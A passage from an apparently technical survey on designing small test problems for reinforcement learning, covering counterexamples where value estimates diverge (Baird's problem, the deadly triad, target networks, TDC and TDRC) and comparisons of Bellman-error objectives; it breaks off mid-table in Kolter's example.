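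The design does not test clear weather separately, where a cautious learner should lose a little and the rival should do well. The training results partly fill this gap, since most training cases were clear and the grouped version also earned some of the highest rewards during training.

### Reusing, building and drawing problems at random

Often a suitable problem already exists. If an algorithm seems to settle on a poor policy because it explores too little, Patterson and colleagues suggest testing it on Riverswim, a chain problem that penalizes this. Researchers can check new code against earlier results on a known problem, and other people have had time to find the problem's flaws. Mountain Car, for instance, began in Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis with continuous actions and a reward for reaching the goal. Sutton and Barto later changed the shape of the hill, the actions and the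 rewards, and their version remained the standard for more than 20 years. Then the Gym library added a cutoff at 200 steps, which made the problem easier for neural networks and the scores harder to compare with older ones.

*Counteractive RL* (2026) illustrates a new learning method on an existing chain problem before moving on to Atari games. It compares the method with epsilon-greedy exploration at rates between 0.15 and 0.25. Epsilon-greedy might do better outside this narrow range, so reusing a problem doesn't by itself make the comparison fair.

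A new problem makes sense when no existing one isolates the fault. Patterson and colleagues advise caution about drawing its transitions and rewards at random, even though this looks more neutral than building the problem by hand, because random MDPs tend not to resemble the problems people care about. They rarely contain long corridors, traps or cliffs. If every action can lead almost anywhere, the agent reaches every state by accident and a mistake has few lasting consequences.

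In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained Learned Policy Gradient, a neural network that learns how to update other agents, on small grid worlds and tested it on simplified Atari games. Training on 5 hand-built grids, which emphasized randomness and the difficulty of tracing a reward back to the action that earned it, gave better results than training on 64 random ones. This is some evidence for building problems by hand, but random problems are still useful for checking code against exact solutions and for finding out whether a fault also appears outside the problem built to provoke it.

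### Designer bias

Patterson and colleagues warn about designers who adjust the problem and the algorithm together. In their example, a researcher runs DQN on a pendulum task and finds that it does surprisingly badly. The researcher adds time limits and random starting positions to make learning easier, and DQN improves. Anyone who then compares DQN with a different kind of algorithm on the modified task is using a problem tuned for DQN, perhaps unintentionally.

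Patterson and colleagues exempt declared diagnostic MDPs from the warning, which makes sense for claims that a fault exists. One valid counterexample refutes the claim that an algorithm always converges, however long the designer searched for it. The exemption doesn't cover claims that the fault is common, because searching for a problem that shows the fault biases any estimate of how often it occurs.

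Even a modest comparison claims both that the old algorithm fails and that the new one does not. Patterson and colleagues point out that the new algorithm's success is much easier to support, since one good setting is enough, while the old algorithm's failure might disappear with settings that nobody tried. They therefore recommend spending more effort on the old algorithm. An exact calculation can also show that a failure does not depend on a particular setting. In the random walk, the faulty learner's values in the table are the same for every stepsize, so tuning the stepsize cannot correct them.

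A designer who declares a problem's purpose in advance can still try 20 problems and publish only the one that worked. Reporting results across the whole range of the key parameter helps more, especially where the effect disappears.

### Automatic search for hard problems

Most experiments fix the problems and vary the algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) automates this approach by using a language model to evolve new versions of SAC, DQN and PPO (a widely used policy-learning algorithm) on 26 fixed task-algorithm pairs. The opposite approach is to fix the algorithms and search for problems on which they perform differently.

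*Learning to Design Games* (2017) trains a maze generator to make the agent's return as low as possible. As Jackson and colleagues note, this objective favors mazes that nobody can solve, from which we learn nothing about the agent. Regret, the difference between the best possible policy's return and the agent's, is a better target because it is zero on an unsolvable maze, where even the best policy fails. Jackson and colleagues extended this idea by measuring how much better the hand-designed algorithm A2C did than their learned one after both had trained on the same grid.

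They ranked 10,000 new grids by this difference and trained a fresh copy of the learned algorithm on the highest-ranking ones. This copy did better on the simplified Atari games than copies trained on the same number of random or hand-built grids. When they repeated the selection throughout training, the resulting algorithm beat the original on 39 of 57 Atari games and lost on 17, although both remained well behind the best hand-designed algorithms. Measuring the difference against A2C also worked better than measuring it against an optimal policy. Jackson and colleagues suspect that using the optimal policy favoured artificially hard grids, since it doesn't account for how long any algorithm needs to learn.

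Jackson and colleagues wanted good training material, but diagnosing why two algorithms differ takes more work. A large gap on a grid shows that they differ there, but the designer still has to simplify the grid until the cause is clear. Some of the highest-ranking grids out of 10,000 will also rank high by chance, so the designer has to check that the gap reappears in new runs.

Theorists find hard problems in other ways. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an algorithm that makes local changes to an MDP to find a "confusing" one, which produces much the same data but makes a previously inferior policy optimal. Policy iteration finds an optimal policy by repeated improvement. *Lower Bounds for Policy Iteration on Multi-action MDPs* (2020) constructs MDPs with $n$ states and $k$ actions and proves that one variant of policy iteration must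 go through a number of policies that grows at least in proportion to $k^{n/2}$ to solve them.

Conserva and Rauber built a software package, Colosseum, that measures how hard an MDP is. One of its measures is the diameter, the expected number of steps the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the hardest pair of states. Another, the environmental value norm, is the largest standard deviation in the value of the next state. They chose 20 MDPs for each of four settings to cover different combinations of these two measures, and agents generally performed worse on the harder MDPs.

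However, measures of general hardness are a poor guide to specific faults. On the deterministic cliff grid, the diameter does not depend on rewards and the value norm is zero, so neither changes if the penalty for a fall rises from 100 to 1,000. Colosseum's third measure is the sum of the reciprocals of the losses from each suboptimal action. A larger penalty increases some of those losses, so the grid becomes slightly easier by this measure.

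## Test cases that make value estimates grow without limit

When states share weights, their value estimates can diverge, meaning they grow without limit. The best-known test cases for this fault give a reward of 0 at every step, so every true value is 0 and any growth is an error.

### Two states that share one weight

Suppose state A has estimated value $w$, state B has estimated value $2w$, and the agent always moves from A to B. *Off-policy Methods with Approximation*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, introduces divergence with this pair, starting from $w = 10$. With a discount of 0.99, the target for A is $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$ and the TD error is 9.8. A stepsize of 0.1 raises $w$ to 10.98. This brings A closer to its old target but also raises B's estimate to 21.96, so the next TD error grows to 10.76.

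In general, the TD error in A is $2\gamma w - w$ and the gradient is 1, so each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)w = \big(1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\big)\,w$$

The weight grows whenever $\gamma$ exceeds ½. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500. A smaller stepsize only slows the growth.

The growth depends on leaving B out of the updates. Suppose that in B the episode ends with probability 0.1 and the agent otherwise stays there. The expected TD error in B is $0.9 \times 0.99 \times 2w - 2w \approx -0.218w$, and the gradient is 2, so an update lowers $w$ by about 4.4%. The agent visits B ten times, on average, for each visit to A. Ten updates in B lower $w$ by 36%, which easily outweighs the 9.8% increase from A. If the episode ends with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in B, the expected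 change over an episode is, for small stepsizes,

$$-\alpha\Big(1 + 2\gamma + \frac{4(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon}\Big)w$$

This is negative for every discount and every $\varepsilon$. But one update in B per update in A is not enough, because $w$ would still gain 9.8% and lose only 4.4%.

Off-policy learning can cause such an imbalance. The agent may leave B by an action that the target policy (the policy whose values it is learning) never takes, so the algorithm gives that step a weight of zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a complete two-state example in which B always leads back to itself. An agent following the target policy would eventually stay in B, but most of the data can still come from A. The correct solution is then a repelling fixed point, so weights that start exactly there stay, and any others move away.

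### Baird's seven-state counterexample

Baird's counterexample shows the same effect in a complete problem with two policies. In the textbook's slightly modified version, one action takes the agent to state 7 and the other takes it to one of states 1 to 6 at random. The target policy always takes the first action. The behavior policy, which gathers the data, takes it with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. The discount factor is 0.99.

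Eight weights determine the seven estimates. The value of state $i$, for $i$ from 1 to 6, is $2w_i + w_8$, and the value of state 7 is $w_7 + 2w_8$. All weights start at 1 except $w_7$, which starts at 10. To take chance out of the experiment, one can compute the expected update in every state and apply the average, which makes one sweep. With a stepsize of 0.01, the estimates develop as follows:

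| | States 1 to 6 | State 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at the start | 3 | 12 |
| Expected TD error at the start | 8.88 | −0.12 |
| Estimate after 1 sweep | 3.13 | 12.15 |
| Estimate after 1,000 sweeps | 564 | 677 |
| True value | 0 | 0 |

The first sweep shows why the estimates grow. The six upper states have estimates far below their targets, so their updates raise $w_8$, which counts once in their own values but twice in the value of state 7. Their common target therefore rises faster than their estimates. Updates in state 7 lower $w_8$, but the TD error there is only 1% of the state's estimate. The expected updates diverge at every stepsize if the discount is above 15/17, or about 0.88.

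The features can represent the correct values exactly. Setting all weights to zero does this, and so does setting them to any multiple of $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, -2)$. The seven feature vectors are also linearly independent, so the weights could represent any set of seven state values.

### The deadly triad

Both problems combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, a combination that Sutton named the deadly triad. Taking away any one of them stops the growth here:

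- With a separate table entry for each state, raising the estimate for A leaves B alone, so the target for A stays put.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the actual return, which is 0, and every update in A moves $w$ towards 0.
- With data from the target policy, the agent updates B, or state 7, often enough to bring its estimate down.

The sweeps above use the true transition probabilities, so sampling and uncertainty do not cause the estimates to grow. Updating all states equally often already counts as off-policy training, because the target policy would visit them in different proportions.

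John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that on-policy TD learning converges with linear features and a fixed policy, but they also gave an example in which it diverges with a nonlinear approximator.

The reassurance about bootstrapping is also weaker when the policy changes with the estimates. In *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (2012), Fairbank and Alonso built a problem in which an agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves twice. Penalties grow with the square of each move and of the final position, so the agent should stay where it is. It always picks the action that looks best under its current value function. Fairbank and Alonso first analyzed algorithms that learn the slope of the value function, with one weight for the slope at each of two steps. For one choice of constants, the matrix that governs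 the weights has eigenvalues of −1 and −50.25, so errors die out. They then computed these two weights from two others, as $w_1 = 10p_1 + p_2$ and $w_2 = -p_1 - p_2$. The new weights can represent the same slopes, but the eigenvalues become $45 \pm 45.2i$. Their real part is positive, so the weights spiral outwards.

Fairbank and Alonso then ran TD learning on the same problem with a little random exploration. TD(0) and SARSA left the correct solution and entered a permanent cycle, so they failed to converge, but their weights did not grow without limit. With other constants, the weights of TD(1) grew throughout the run. TD(1) learns from complete returns and does not bootstrap, and under a fixed policy it is ordinary gradient descent on an error. Here, however, each update also changed the policy, and therefore the returns used as targets. These results come from simulations, while the results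 for learning slopes follow from the eigenvalues.

### Least-squares fits and target networks

Small steps towards a moving target can make value estimates grow without limit. Fitting the weights fully to each set of targets before computing new ones prevents this on Baird's problem. The weights there can match any seven targets exactly, so the procedure is the same as dynamic programming with a table.

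Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that it can fail when the weights cannot match every target. Their example is the pair A and B, with an episode that ends from B with probability $\varepsilon$. Given the current weight $w_k$, the targets are $2\gamma w_k$ for A and $2(1-\varepsilon)\gamma w_k$ for B. The least-squares fit to both is

$$w_{k+1} = \frac{6 - 4\varepsilon}{5}\,\gamma\, w_k$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each fit multiplies the weight by 1.109. The targets are $1.98w_k$ for A and $1.78w_k$ for B. No single weight can match both, and the best compromise makes both estimates larger than the old ones.

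Learning with a target network, as DQN does, lies between these two procedures because the algorithm makes a limited number of updates before refreshing the target. On Baird's problem, *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) found divergence when the target was refreshed every 1, 5 or 10 updates and convergence when it was refreshed every 500. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) also found that its target-network algorithms converged on this problem, both for a fixed target policy and for learning to act, whereas the standard versions failed even with mild regularization.

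However, a target network cannot stop the weight from growing for the pair A and B. With one shared weight, the new weight at each refresh is a weighted average of the old weight and the full least-squares fit. In the example above, this average lies between $w_k$ and $1.109w_k$, so the weight grows at every refresh.

A longer interval between target updates can even cause divergence. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives a two-state problem with features of 1 and −10, in which 99% of the updates come from the state whose feature is 1. At a discount of 0.9, fitting the weight fully to each target multiplies it by about −4, while a single expected update with a stepsize of 0.1 takes it exactly to the correct value of 0. Two updates per target multiply the weight by −0.80, so it still converges, but three multiply it by −1.44,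 so it diverges.

Lee and Lim also give an example of the reverse. In a problem with one state, a feature of 10 and a discount of 0.9, full fits converge, but each update with a stepsize of 0.5 multiplies the weight by −4. Any stepsize below 0.2 would work. An experimenter whose estimates grow without limit should therefore try much smaller stepsizes before blaming the deadly triad.

Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain why neither method's convergence guarantees the other's. When used to evaluate a fixed policy with linear features, TD learning, target networks and full fits are all methods for solving the same linear equations. They differ in the matrix that scales each correction, and this matrix can determine whether the corrections shrink. When features are linearly dependent, making more updates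 per target can cause divergence unless the stepsize is small enough.

The guarantee in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* holds only if repeated full fits are stable, the stepsize is small enough for the fitting itself, and each target is kept for enough updates. The paper proves that adding a suitable penalty can make full fits stable without changing the solution. If the stepsizes shrink to zero, the target network adds no protection, because the total movement between refreshes also shrinks.

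### Gradient TD, TDC and TDRC

TD learning can diverge because its update is not the gradient of any fixed error. It follows the gradient of the current estimate but ignores how the same weights move the target. Gradient TD methods correct this by descending the projected Bellman error, the part of the Bellman error that the chosen features can represent. They need a second set of weights, $h$, to predict the TD error from the features. If $x$ and $x'$ are the feature vectors of the current and next states, the variant known as TDC uses

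$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\rho\big(\delta x - \gamma (h^\top x)\,x'\big)$$

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\alpha\big(\rho\delta - h^\top x\big)x$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy, and $\eta$ sets how fast the second weights learn compared with the first.

In state A, $\rho = 1$, $x = 1$ and $x' = 2$. If all updates come from A and $h$ equals the TD error $\delta$, then $w$ changes by $\alpha(\delta - 2\gamma\delta) = -\alpha(2\gamma-1)^2 w$. With a stepsize of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the weight shrinks by 9.6% per update instead of growing by 9.8%. The related algorithm GTD2 uses $h$ for the whole update and tends to learn more slowly.

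Patterson varied $\eta$, choosing the best $\alpha$ for each setting, and found that TDC is hard to tune. On Baird's problem, a small $\eta$ made the correction too weak and caused large oscillations. On three versions of a five-state random walk, small values worked best, and TDC behaved almost like plain TD. To choose $\eta$, a user would need to know in advance which kind of problem they had.

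TDRC, or TD with regularized corrections, was designed to remove this choice. It sets $\eta$ to 1 and subtracts $\alpha\beta h$ from the second weights at each update, which keeps the correction small when its estimate is mostly noise. At $\beta = 0$ the algorithm is TDC, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches TD. The default is $\beta = 1$.

Patterson compared TDRC with several rivals over 3,000 updates on five small problems: the three random walks, Baird's problem and Boyan's chain (a row of 13 states with overlapping features). Each algorithm had 200 runs per problem. TDRC performed nearly identically to TD on the four problems where TD works. On Baird's problem, TD diverged, as did V-trace, a variant that limits the ratios $\rho$ to reduce noise. A hybrid of TD and gradient TD oscillated. TDRC stayed stable but learned slightly more slowly than TDC.

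Despite these results, the default setting is not always safe. Patterson's convergence theorem puts an upper limit on $\beta$ when TD itself is unstable. If all updates come from A, the limit is $2\gamma - 1$, or 0.98 at a discount of 0.99, and the default narrowly exceeds it. The weight then grows by about 0.19% per update at a stepsize of 0.1, which could easily go unnoticed in a short run. If A and B get equally many updates and the episode ends from B with probability 0.1, the limit falls to 0.27. A setting of 0.1 would be within both limits, and Patterson found that even this small amount of regularization often improved on TDC.

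Passing Baird's problem is therefore weak evidence that a method is stable in general. The expected updates, taken equally often from every state at a discount of 0.99 and with suitable stepsizes, give these results:

| Method | Baird's problem | A and B, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | diverges | diverges |
| Full least-squares fits | converges | diverges |
| Target network, long refresh interval | converges | diverges |
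| TDC | converges | converges |
| TDRC, $\beta = 1$ | converges | diverges |

Results also depend on the error measure. Patterson used the projected Bellman error, which can be almost zero while the values are still wrong. In the textbook chapter's run of TDC on Baird's problem, that error was close to zero after 1,000 steps, but the square root of the value error was still almost 2. The algorithm was converging, but extremely slowly, because the error it minimized was already so small. *High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) ran 100 much longer trials of TDC on the same problem and reported an error below 0.01 after 100,000 steps.

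Several newer results address speed, tuning and gaps in the theory. *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) presents Impression GTD, a variant whose error on this problem falls by a constant factor per step. *Stabilizing Temporal Difference Learning via Implicit Stochastic Recursion* (2025) makes TDC less sensitive to its stepsize by using the new weights on both sides of the update equation, which damps large steps. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TDC converges with eligibility traces, which spread each update over recently visited states. Earlier proofs for that case required forcing the weights back into a bounded region.

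### Emphatic TD, normalization and adaptive stepsizes

Emphatic TD keeps the ordinary TD update but changes how much each state counts, so that the updates match the target policy's own visits. It multiplies each update by an emphasis $M$, which follows

$$M_t = 1 + \gamma \rho_{t-1} M_{t-1}$$

In expectation, this makes the estimates on Baird's problem converge to the correct values, but the emphasis varies enormously in individual runs. The ratio $\rho$ is 7 when the behavior policy chooses state 7 and 0 otherwise. The average emphasis is 100, but five such choices in a row, which occur in about one of every 16,800 sequences of five actions, raise it to at least 18,000. Sutton and Barto report that the variance makes consistent experimental results nearly impossible to get, so an algorithm can pass a test that computes only expected updates and still be unusable on this problem.

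Other remedies change the network. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) stabilized TD on Baird's problem by combining a small penalty on large weights with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range. Most of the benefit came from the normalization, and the penalty alone made little difference.

Adaptive stepsizes can make divergence harder to see. Adagrad, for example, divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared steps. With updates only from A, the weight then grows in proportion to the square root of the number of updates instead of exponentially. Starting from 1 with a base stepsize of 0.1, it reaches only about 28 after 10,000 updates. It still grows without limit, but a plot of a few hundred updates would look harmless. Patterson used Adagrad for all the algorithms in the comparison, and TD still diverged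 on Baird's problem.

### Guarantees that survive the counterexamples

A counterexample proves that an algorithm isn't guaranteed to converge in general, but it doesn't show how often value estimates grow without limit, for instance in agents that play Atari games. The algorithm may still be guaranteed to converge without the conditions that the counterexample relies on.

Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, prove such a guarantee for unmodified TD. Their main condition is that every possible move between two states can also happen in the opposite direction. For each pair of states, they divide the probability of moving one way by the probability of moving back, and compare this ratio under the two policies. If the ratios never differ by more than a factor of $c$, TD converges whenever

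$$\gamma < \frac{2}{c+1}$$

One example is a random walk with reflecting ends, in which the target policy moves right 60% of the time and the behavior policy 50%. The ratios are 1.5 and 1, so $c = 1.5$ and TD is guaranteed to converge for any discount below 0.8. At a discount of 0.99, $c$ can be at most about 1.02, so the policies have to be almost identical. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and TD may well converge when it isn't met. The theorem doesn't cover Baird's problem because the target policy there never leaves state 7.

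It is an open question whether Q-learning can diverge when the agent mostly follows its own estimates. Baird-like examples make it diverge under a fixed behavior policy, but Sutton and Barto knew of no example under epsilon-greedy exploration, and of no proof that it could not diverge there. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which larger weights make the usual policies greedier, which exploits errors in the estimates and pushes the weights up further.

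In 2024, Sean Meyn studied a policy that breaks this loop. It mixes random actions with a softmax rule, which favors actions with higher estimates, and divides the estimates by the size of the weights when that size exceeds 1. Doubling large weights then leaves the policy unchanged. Meyn proved that with this policy, the weights in linear Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed bound. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) also proved how fast the expected squared size of the weights falls towards a bounded region. Their proof needs shrinking stepsizes and suitable exploration settings, but no target network or replay buffer.

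Weights that stay bounded may still not converge, since they could keep moving inside the region forever. Lee and Lim give a condition for convergence to a single solution. Linear Q-learning follows one linear rule until the action with the highest estimated value changes in some state, and then it switches to another rule. The expected updates converge if the weights' error would shrink for every possible sequence of switches. Failing this condition does not prove divergence, because a real run may never produce the harmful sequences.

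*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) constructs a problem with one state and two actions in which more epsilon-greedy exploration creates a new fixed point. Q-learning cannot converge to this fixed point, even though the greedy policy there is optimal.

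## Test cases in which learning settles on wrong values

An algorithm can converge and still learn the wrong values. When the features cannot represent the true values, learning settles on an approximation that depends on which error the algorithm minimizes. On some very small problems, minimizing a commonly used error makes the value error hundreds of times larger than it needs to be.

### Value error and Bellman error

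A learner cannot compute its value error, the average squared distance between estimated and true values. It can only check whether its estimates fit together as the Bellman equation requires. The Bellman error in a state is the expected TD error there:

$$\Delta_w(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s) \,\big|\, s\big]$$

To get one number for all states, the designer chooses a penalty and averages it over the states, with the same weights $d(s)$ as in the value error. The three usual choices are

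$$\sum_s d(s)\,\Delta_w(s)^2, \qquad \sum_s d(s)\,|\Delta_w(s)|, \qquad \sum_s d(s)\,p_\tau\big(\Delta_w(s)\big)$$

which are the squared, absolute and Huber Bellman errors. The Huber function $p_\tau$ is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$p_\tau(x) = \begin{cases} x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le \tau \\ 2\tau|x| - \tau^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of $\tau = 1$, an error of 10 costs 19 instead of 100.

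The projected Bellman error counts only the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. Let $\Pi$ replace any function of the states with the closest one that the features can produce, where $d$ weights the distance. Then

$$\text{PBE}(w) = \sum_s d(s)\,\big(\Pi\Delta_w\big)(s)^2$$

With linear features $x(s)$, the projected Bellman error is zero exactly when $\sum_s d(s)\,\Delta_w(s)\,x(s) = 0$. The expected TD update is the left side times the stepsize, so the error is zero at TD's fixed point.

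If every state has its own table entry and the data cover every state, all these errors reach zero only at the true values, because the Bellman equation has one solution. The true values also minimize all of these errors in Baird's problem, where the shared weights can represent them exactly. The errors have different minima because of state aliasing, where different states have the same or dependent features, so their values cannot be set independently. Some states then usually keep a nonzero Bellman error, and the penalty determines which ones.

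### One weight, two states and a reward

The pair A and B from the divergence examples shows how much the penalty matters. The estimated values are again $w$ for A and $2w$ for B, but moving from A to B now earns a reward of 1. All other rewards are 0. At each step in B, the episode ends with probability 0.01, a number chosen here for illustration. The discount is 0.99. The true values are 1 for A and 0 for B. The agent visits B 100 times, on average, for each visit to A.

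The Bellman errors are

$$\Delta(A) = 1 + 0.99 \cdot 2w - w = 1 + 0.98w$$

$$\Delta(B) = 0.99 \cdot 0.99 \cdot 2w - 2w = -0.0398w$$

Weighting the two states by their visits gives these solutions:

| Error minimized | $w$ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Value error, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value error | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 1 |
| Absolute Bellman error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.003 |
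| Huber Bellman error, $\tau = 0.01$ | −0.062 | −0.062 | −0.124 | 2.7 |
| Projected Bellman error (TD) | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.287 | 9.0 |
| Squared Bellman error | −0.876 | −0.876 | −1.752 | 311 |

At $w = 0$, the estimate for B is correct and A has a Bellman error of 1. Squaring gives this large error more weight relative to small ones. Lowering $w$ reduces the error in A, because the target for A, $1 + 1.98w$, falls faster than the estimate. At $w = -0.876$, the error in A is only 0.14, while the error in B has risen to 0.035. Over one visit to A and 100 visits to B, the sum of squared errors falls from 1 to 0.14, but the sum of absolute errors rises from 1 to 3.6.

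An error of 0.035 in B is small, but it recurs at every step until the episode ends. Its discounted sum is $0.035/(1 - 0.99 \cdot 0.99) \approx 1.75$, which is the difference between the estimate for B and its true value.

The Huber error helps here only if its threshold $\tau$ is below about 0.14. Above that, both remaining errors fall in the quadratic part, and the solution is the same as for the squared error.

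### Double sampling

Random transitions cause a separate problem, even when a table stores a separate value for each state. Suppose the agent moves from state X to Y or Z with equal probability. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from Y and 0 from Z, and there is no discounting. The true values are ½ for X, 1 for Y and 0 for Z. With these values, the Bellman error at X is zero, because ½ is the average of 1 and 0. But every sampled TD error at X is either +½ or −½, so its square is always ¼.

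A learner that minimizes the average squared TD error therefore settles on ¾ for Y and ¼ for Z. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives the general relation, which for rewards that depend only on the state and action is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2 \mid s,a] = \Delta(s,a)^2 + \gamma^2\,\text{Var}\big(V(s') \mid s,a\big)$$

The variance depends on the estimates, so the learner can reduce it by making the possible next states look alike.

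An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error requires two next states sampled independently from the same state. In X, the product of the two TD errors is ¼ when both samples give the same next state and −¼ when they differ, which averages to the correct value of 0. Gradient descent also needs one sample for the TD error and another for its gradient. Baird proposed this double sampling in 1995, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that it requires a simulator that can restart from the same state.

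There are several ways to avoid needing a second sample. In a deterministic environment, it would be identical to the first, so one is enough. Gradient TD methods replace one of the samples with a second set of weights. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) measures the error over a language model's complete answer instead of over single transitions, and needs only one answer per prompt.

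An aliased version of the problem, which Patterson takes from earlier work by Sutton and colleagues, replaces X with two equally common starting states that look identical to the learner, one always leading to Y and the other to Z. The learner gets the same data as before, but the transitions are now deterministic, and the true squared Bellman error is smallest at ¾ for Y and ¼ for Z. An algorithm that is given only the features cannot distinguish the two problems, so it cannot find the minimum in both. Patterson describes the squared Bellman error as not learnable for this kind of reason. Minimizing the projected Bellman error gives Y and Z their correct values in both versions. In the aliased version, the correct values minimize the absolute Bellman error, but so does an estimate of ½ everywhere.

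The order of averaging also matters for the Huber function. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) points out that many DQN implementations apply it to individual TD errors and then average, which is different from applying it to the Bellman error. Suppose an episode ends immediately, with a reward of −1,000 one time in 100 and 0 otherwise. The true value is −10, and with a tabular value function, all three Bellman errors give this answer. Applying the Huber function with $\tau = 1$ to each TD error clips the effect of the rare large loss so much that the estimate is about −0.01.

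### Five problems for comparing fixed points

Patterson, Liao and White built a set of small prediction problems to find out when each Bellman error gives good values. They computed the solutions directly from the transitions and rewards, so stepsizes and sampling noise had no influence:

| Problem | States and rewards | Features |
|---|---|---|
| HardAlias-1 | Row of 8 states. The agent starts at the left, moves right 90% of the time and gets −1 per step until it leaves on the right. | The first, third and last states share one feature. The other five states share three. |
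| HardAlias-2 | The pair A and B, with a reward of 1 for the move from A to B. | One shared weight |
| Outlier | From an entry state, the episode ends with −1,000 with probability 0.01. Otherwise the agent enters the middle of a 49-state walk with −1 at the left end and +1 at the right. | Five outputs of a random neural network |
| SmallChain | 5-state random walk with −1 at the left end and +1 at the right | Random network with about half as many outputs as states |
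| BigChain | The same with 19 states | The same |

The random networks stay fixed, and only the linear weights on their outputs can change. The two chains are off-policy because the target policy moves left 90% of the time, while the behavior policy moves left and right equally often.

As the designers expected, the absolute and Huber errors did better on the first three problems, and the squared error did better on the chains. The largest difference was on HardAlias-2, where the squared error's solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber error's. Patterson reports a similar gap between the squared and absolute errors in the thesis. A gap this large doesn't require an extreme setting. If the episode in the worked example ends from B with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, the squared error's solution has about 21 times the value error of the absolute error's solution. The Huber result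 requires a low threshold, because with these rewards and features a threshold of 1 would give the same solution as the squared error.

On Outlier, the Huber error did best, but only negligibly better than the absolute error. On the chains, both did only slightly worse than the squared error. Patterson, Liao and White suggest that someone who knows nothing about a problem might prefer one of these two errors, since they do only slightly worse on easy problems and avoid the worst results on hard ones.

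The five problems are a weak basis for that advice. The designers said they wanted to show differences between the errors, not to prove that any one is best, and Patterson calls the problems "highly cherry-picked". Patterson also found it surprisingly difficult to design a problem on which the squared error did better by a comparable margin. That difficulty is more informative than the scores, but it comes from one group's search. The study shows that squaring can do great damage under aliasing, but not how often features in practice resemble those of HardAlias-2.

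### Why squared and Huber projected errors share a fixed point

The Huber error largely loses its advantage on these problems once the learner uses only its own features. The projected Huber error works like the projected squared error, except that the function representing the Bellman errors must stay between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Patterson, Liao and White prove that both projected errors have the same solution.

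At TD's fixed point, the features cannot represent any of the remaining Bellman error, so its projection is zero. Zero lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so the restriction changes nothing there. Away from the fixed point, the features can represent some of the error, and the restriction may shrink that part but cannot remove it. The projected Huber error therefore has no additional zeros. In the pair A and B, minimizing either projected error gives $w \approx 0.143$ for any threshold.

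The theorem requires a threshold above zero. It also requires that the function representing the Bellman errors come from the same class as the value estimates, and that this class be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Linear functions of fixed features form a convex class, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not, so the theorem doesn't establish what happens when a network learns Cliff World.

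If the Bellman errors have additional features, the two solutions can differ. Patterson, Liao and White tried this with five extra features, and also tried using no projection. In most cases, full projection gave the most accurate values. They conclude that much of the robustness comes from the projection, and that the Huber function mainly helps during learning, before the estimates settle. The pair A and B supports this only in part. Projection reduces the squared error's result from 311 times the smallest possible value error to 9 times, but the absolute error without projection gives an even lower value error.

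They then tested learning from sampled data on SmallChain, Baird's problem and the two HardAlias problems, with 100 runs per setting. The Huber algorithms often worked well over a wider range of stepsizes than those based on squared errors. On SmallChain, which the designers had chosen to favor squared errors, the algorithms based on absolute and Huber errors had much smaller errors, probably because they converged faster. The version of TDC for the absolute error often failed to learn useful values, even though that error has a good minimum.

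### Kolter's example

TD's fixed point does not always minimize the value error. For on-policy data and linear features, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that the square root of its value error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest possible. In some settings, this bound tightens to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 7 at a discount of 0.99. In the pair A and B, TD's value error is 9 times the smallest possible, so the ratio of the square roots is 3.

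Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, showed that no such limit exists for off-policy data. His example has two states, and from either one the next state is equally likely to be the first or the second. The discount is 0.99, and the rewards make the true values 1 and 1.05. The features are 1 and $1.05 + \varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a weight of $w = 1$, the estimates are 1 and 1.051, almost exactly the true values.

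Let $p$ be the share of the data that comes from the first state. Under the target policy $p$ would be ½. Setting the expected TD update to zero gives the fixed point for other shares:

| $p$ | TD's fixed point $w$ | Minimum of the squared Bellman error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
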